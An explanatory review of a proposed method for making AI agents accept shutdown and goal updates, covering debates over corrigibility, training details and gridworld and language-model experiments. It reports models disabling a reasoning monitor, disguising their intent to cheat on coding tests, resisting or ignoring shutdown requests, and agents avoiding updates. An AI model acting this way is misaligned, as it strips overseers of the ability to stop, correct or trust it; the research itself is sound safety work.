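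Hudson and Harms debated this in 2024, before Hudson published the transformation. Hudson described corrigibility as a modifier that could apply to many goals. Harms asked how a corrigible paperclip maximiser would trade corrigibility off against paperclips, since it could always use spare time, money or computing power to become a little more transparent or cautious. If it made paperclips instead, Harms would call it only "semi-corrigible". Hudson was willing to call it corrigible and to treat writing useful self-criticism as a separate property that developers might want.

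On Harms's question, the transformed agent will spend time reporting its flaws only if the original goal gives it a reason to, because it still ranks base actions by that goal. Hudson therefore relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to request shutdown. This is a weakness if the original goal is wrong, since people may then need the agent's help to discover the mistake.

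Manipulation raises a similar problem. Harms pointed out that Soares and colleagues also said a corrigible agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson treated this as a matter for safe exploration too, and argued that the agent's ranking of outcomes could include a preference against manipulation. Harms asked how anyone could look at the physical universe in 100 years and tell whether someone had been manipulated in 2032.

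Hudson replied that the ranking could include the history that led to each outcome, but that nobody knows how to specify every kind of manipulation a superintelligent AI might invent. Harms thought it was easy to train an agent to care about past events, since rewards can teach a robot to do backflips. Hudson answered that such a robot learns only some kinds of backflip, while an agent must learn to avoid every kind of manipulation.

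Harms also argues that an agent can be catastrophic without resisting anyone. A paperclip maximiser might manipulate people because they are useful for making paperclips, and burn the biosphere because it is fuel. Hudson writes that people could halt a corrigible paperclip maximiser partway through a takeover by saying "please stop". That would work only if someone noticed in time and could still reach a designated channel.

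Hudson's main criticism of CAST is that Harms's examples don't seem to belong to a single concept. If it is dangerous to give an agent any second goal, developers need to know exactly what corrigibility includes. Hudson would start with the most basic requirement, such as obeying a shutdown button, and add others where it falls short. Harms likens this to building an animal one organ at a time, and warns that an agent trained to maximise its own "shutdownability" would fake any traits developers tried to add later. This warning applies less to the transformed agent, which doesn't try to maximise its chance of being shut down and has no reason to resist further training through a designated channel.

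Harms, who also posts as Raelifin, doesn't present CAST as safe, and calls it "extremely dangerous" in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The case for it is partly about what training tends to produce. Harms considers some traits, such as thinking only locally, "anti-natural" because they conflict with ways of thinking that are useful for almost any task. A discount factor of zero doesn't require the transformed agent to think only locally, because the agent still needs long-range forecasts to calculate its current reward. Training therefore has to stop it from caring about later rewards without stopping it from thinking ahead.

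## Training on transformed goals and the experimental results

The transformed reward depends on Q(s, a₀), the value of taking an action while refusing updates. This value is easy to calculate in the two-path example but impossible to calculate for most real tasks, so the agent has to learn to predict it. Errors in that prediction make the agent's reward wrong.

### How the agent learns its own reward

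Hudson uses actor-critic training, a standard method in which one neural network has two outputs. The actor chooses what to do, including whether to accept updates. The critic predicts the future discounted reward under the original goal. Both outputs draw on the same information and processing, so Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs. A person could make the predictions instead, but the agent would then perform worse.

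The training loop works like this:

1. The actor chooses a base action and decides whether to accept updates.
2. The agent acts, and the training program stores what happened and any reward under the original goal.
3. When the actor next chooses to accept updates, the program goes back over the stored steps and samples several possible actions for each situation.
4. The critic predicts what each action would be worth if the agent refused updates. That prediction is the action's reward, plus the bonus δ if the action accepts them.
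5. The program makes actions with above-average rewards more likely, and corrects the critic using the rewards the agent actually received.

In the two-path example, the four choices had transformed rewards of 19.16, 20.16, 15.61 and 16.61. If the agent starts out equally likely to make any of them, the average is 17.89. Taking the direct path beats this average by 2.28 if the agent accepts shutdown and by 1.28 if it refuses, so early training makes both choices more likely. Once the agent nearly always takes the direct path, the average rises above 19.16 and training begins to discourage refusal. Hudson suggests that whenever the program samples the accepting or refusing version of an action, it should add the other version, so that each training step compares the two directly.

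Training changes the agent's goal, so it is a kind of update. Hudson's algorithm therefore changes the network only when the actor has chosen to accept updates, and it stores experience from other steps until then. An agent that stopped accepting updates altogether would also stop learning.

The critic also needs training data on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the agent never refused, and the critic wrongly estimated that refusing on the direct path was worth no more than accepting, which is worth 1.92. The direct path would then have a transformed reward of at most 2.92, compared with 16.61 for the detour, and training would teach the agent to disable the requests.

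Hudson therefore proposes making some requests fail during training even when the actor has chosen to accept them. The chance of failure would shrink as training went on, and Hudson conjectures that it could approach zero. In the meantime, developers could repeat an important request. If each request had a 5 percent chance of failing, two in a row would both fail once in 400 times.

When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same result, so Hudson suggests using those steps to train both predictions. This requires less data but can bias the critic's estimates if requests tend to arrive when things are going badly. In the coin-toss example, a mechanical arm presses the button on tails, so every toss without a request comes up heads and gives a reward of 10. If the agent sees 100 tosses, half of them tails, and refuses a tenth of the requests, the critic's estimate for refusing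 will be based on 50 tosses with a reward of 10 and 5 with a reward of 0. These average 9.09 instead of the true 5, which would give the agent a reason to build the arm after all. Counting each refusal ten times would correct the average, but Hudson's account of the training doesn't include such a correction.

Rewarding a critic for accuracy can cause another problem. Because the critic shares a network with the actor, it could become more accurate by steering the actor towards actions with predictable results. Hudson addresses this by having two critics compete, so that one gains only what the other loses. This still rewards accuracy but removes the benefit of making the actor more predictable.

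### Garriga-Alonso's objections to the training

Besides questioning causal decision theory, Garriga-Alonso doubted that the method suited the way developers now train agents. Most reinforcement learning, including for language models, adjusts a policy directly by making successful actions more likely. The formula for the transformed reward seems better suited to an older kind of agent, which estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest value.

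Hudson replied that the critic's estimates can also guide a policy, by showing which sampled actions are better than average. For a language model, a single action may be a long string of tokens (the pieces of text it produces). The critic could then estimate the value of the situation before and after the whole string, without evaluating each possible action separately. This answers the objection in principle, but although Hudson trained the gridworld agents with an actor and a critic, he has not yet trained a language model on a transformed goal.

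Garriga-Alonso also noted that the critic must first learn how well an agent does when it can ignore shutdown. That means running such an agent for many steps, which seemed feasible only in a simulation. Hudson answered that a pretrained model with a good understanding of the world would need far fewer steps, and that any method for training very capable agents faces a similar danger. The second reply is only partly convincing, because although agents may misbehave early in any training, most methods don't require them to carry on after someone has asked them to stop. Training in a simulation would be safer, but the critic's predictions would then also have to hold for real shutdown requests.

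The last objection was that agents trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward, or anything else. Hudson agreed that current models probably don't pursue reward. But a model without goals has less reason to resist shutdown, and the transformed reward would still reinforce accepting updates at every step. Hudson also expects a network to care only about the present until training makes it care about the future, so it should accept updates from the start. That may be less true of language models, which have already learned from much writing by people with long-term plans. If training produces a habit of accepting updates but not the transformed goal, the theorems don't apply, and only experiments can show how far the habit extends.

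### Accepting shutdown in a gridworld

Hudson's first experiment uses a gridworld, a small map made of squares, based on a 2017 set of AI safety tests by Leike and colleagues. To reach its target, the agent has to cross two tiles, each with a 90 percent chance of triggering shutdown. One tile is a designated channel for shutdown requests, which the agent can refuse. The other tile is undesignated, and the agent can avoid being shut down by it only by pressing a button that disables it. Another button disables the designated tile. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one working and accept any shutdown request from it.

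Hudson compared five kinds of agent. The first had ordinary actor-critic training and could refuse shutdown requests. Two others received an extra reward for accepting shutdown, 2 for one and 128 for the other, while reaching the target earned 32. The fourth could not refuse, and the fifth had the transformed goal with a bonus of 8. Hudson trained each kind 64 times from different random starting points. Every agent learned first from 512 demonstrations of good routes in which it refused all requests, and then from 1,024 attempts of its own.

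The table gives the percentage of runs with each result when only the designated tile was working at the start.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused a request | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.81 | 85.94 | 0.00 | 89.06 |
| Small reward for shutdown | 7.81 | 84.38 | 0.00 | 87.50 |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9.38 | 82.81 | 0.00 | 89.06 |
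| Unable to refuse | 1.56 | 0.00 | 79.69 | 70.31 |
| Transformed goal | 92.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.81 |

When both tiles were working, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89.06 percent of runs. It never refused a request, but requests came only about 90 percent of the time. The other agents again accepted shutdown in less than 10 percent of runs. Agents that could not refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5 percent of these runs. As Hudson's theory predicts, ordinary agents that could refuse usually left the tile working and ignored the shutdown requests.

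The comparison with the large reward tells us little about the reward itself, because the agents trained on it hadn't learned to pursue it. An agent that earns 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the target should prefer to shut down. If no request came, its best move would be to step back onto the tile until one did. Hudson acknowledges that these agents never learned to do so, and they accepted shutdown in only 9.38 percent of runs. One likely reason is that they earned the 128 only when they accepted a request that had arrived, whereas the transformed agent received its bonus for every choice to accept.

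Some of the agents that could not refuse also seem to have learned the task poorly. In the table, about 28 percent of their runs ended without the agent shutting down or reaching the target. The result still shows that the transformed goal is easier to learn than the alternatives in this setting, at least with this amount of training.

When the designated tile was switched off from the start, the transformed agent reached the target in every run. Most of the other agents reached it in at least 96.88 percent of runs, but agents that could not refuse reached it in only 62.5 percent when the undesignated tile still worked. The transformation therefore did not visibly reduce performance when no designated request could arrive.

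The rival method, which trains agents to have no preference about how long they run, can reduce performance more than Hudson's does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a gridworld in which pressing a button gives the agent three extra steps to collect coins. An agent that has fully learned the intended pattern presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

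### Accepting a new goal

The second gridworld tested whether an agent would let people change its goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it triggered an update request 90 percent of the time. If the agent accepted, a different policy took over, picking ripe fruit and avoiding unripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and to accept the update when requested.

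Hudson trained each kind of agent 32 times and tested it on maps with fruit on 60, 40 or 20 percent of the squares. On these maps, in that order, the transformed agents accepted an update in 97.67, 98.19 and 94.96 percent of tests. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so in 96.41, 88.01 and 74.41 percent, while ordinary agents accepted in about 5 percent.

The agents with the large reward almost never refused an update, so their figures were lower mostly because they rarely picked supervised fruit. Hudson found that they often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, and suggests that the reward was too infrequent for them to learn the task well. The transformed agent's bonus gave it no reason to search for supervised fruit in this way.

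Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid them. On the maps with the most fruit, they picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits but only 0.33 supervised ones. This avoidance also led them to pick fewer ripe fruits, 5.44 compared with 8.09 for ordinary agents, which could refuse updates.

### Language models and a monitor they could disable

Hudson's test on language models uses ImpossibleBench, a 2025 collection of coding tasks by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradict the instructions. A program can pass only by exploiting the tests, and Hudson told the models to do this. Being caught intending to cheat stood in for shutdown. Another model monitored their written reasoning, and the prompt warned that their code would not run if the monitor detected such an intention.

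Hudson gave 64 tasks to each of three models, with three versions of the prompt. In the first, the models had no way to disable the monitor. In the second, they could disable it. The third also allowed this, but replaced the original goal with a description of a transformed one. The table compares the last two versions. The figures for disguised reasoning are the average probability the monitor assigned to a model trying to hide its cheating, given that it had cheated.

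| Model | Disabled monitor, original goal (%) | Disabled monitor, transformed goal (%) | Disguised reasoning, original goal (%) | Disguised reasoning, transformed goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 3.1 | 46.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 73.4 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 0.1 |

In the version without a way to disable the monitor, disguised reasoning averaged 16.2 percent, and Kimi-K2.5 again accounted for most of it. The models still passed the tests by cheating in 87.0 percent of cases with the second prompt and 92.2 percent with the third, so they hadn't become more cautious about the task itself. As in the gridworlds, they kept pursuing the original aim but no longer interfered with the means of stopping them.

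It is much less clear that the transformed goal caused the change. The third prompt spelled out the behaviour that Hudson's theory predicts, telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not actually disable it. A closer test would describe the reward and let the models work out what to do. The third prompt also dropped the aim of not being caught, which the other two included.

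Kimi-K2.5's results suggest that this second change mattered. According to Hudson's theory, a model that acts as if it will disable the monitor has no incentive to hide its reasoning from it. But with the second prompt, Kimi-K2.5 actually disabled the monitor in 87.5 percent of tasks and still averaged 46.6 percent for disguised reasoning. The fall to 0.2 percent is therefore probably due more to the new wording than to the incentive.

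Ordinary instructions can have equally large effects. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models, partway through a series of maths problems, that they would soon be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer.

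To separate the two explanations, Hudson's experiment would need a fourth prompt that keeps the original goal, including the aim of not being caught, and adds a plain instruction to leave the monitor on. If that prompt worked as well as the transformed goal, the experiment would be evidence that models follow instructions rather than that the transformation changes their incentives. Hudson describes the test as working only "at the prompt level" and expects training on the transformed reward to give more robust results.

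The monitor caught nearly every model that cheated, including those that tried to disguise their reasoning. Hudson takes this as a sign that models can't yet hide their reasoning without extra help.

### Shutdown requests during realistic work

Hudson's coding test gave the models a reason to escape the monitor. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models under more ordinary conditions. It inserted shutdown requests at different points in records of coding work and asked the models to respond. The models could check whether each request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

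The signature serves much the same purpose as Hudson's designated channel. In a version of the test without it, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5 percent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from zero to 23.0 percent. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Qwen stopped for none. A language model with a transformed goal would face the same difficulty, because it must recognise a designated request before it can treat it differently from others. The gridworld agents did not have this problem, because the map showed them which tile was which.

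Models that recognize a valid request don't always comply with it. In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, and some models gave finishing the task first as their reason. Hudson's bonus for accepting is meant to train away this behaviour, and tests like these could show whether it does. They would not show whether a model tries to prevent people from making a request, because every request in *ShutdownMod* arrives regardless of what the model has done.

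The transformation has drawn little public response so far, and there seem to be no published replications. *ShutdownMod* and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discuss other proposals for making agents accept shutdown, including Thornley's, but neither mentions Hudson's. Hudson announced plans to adapt the same mechanism to give agents a reason to permit supervision, and has since published a follow-up to the 2025 post.
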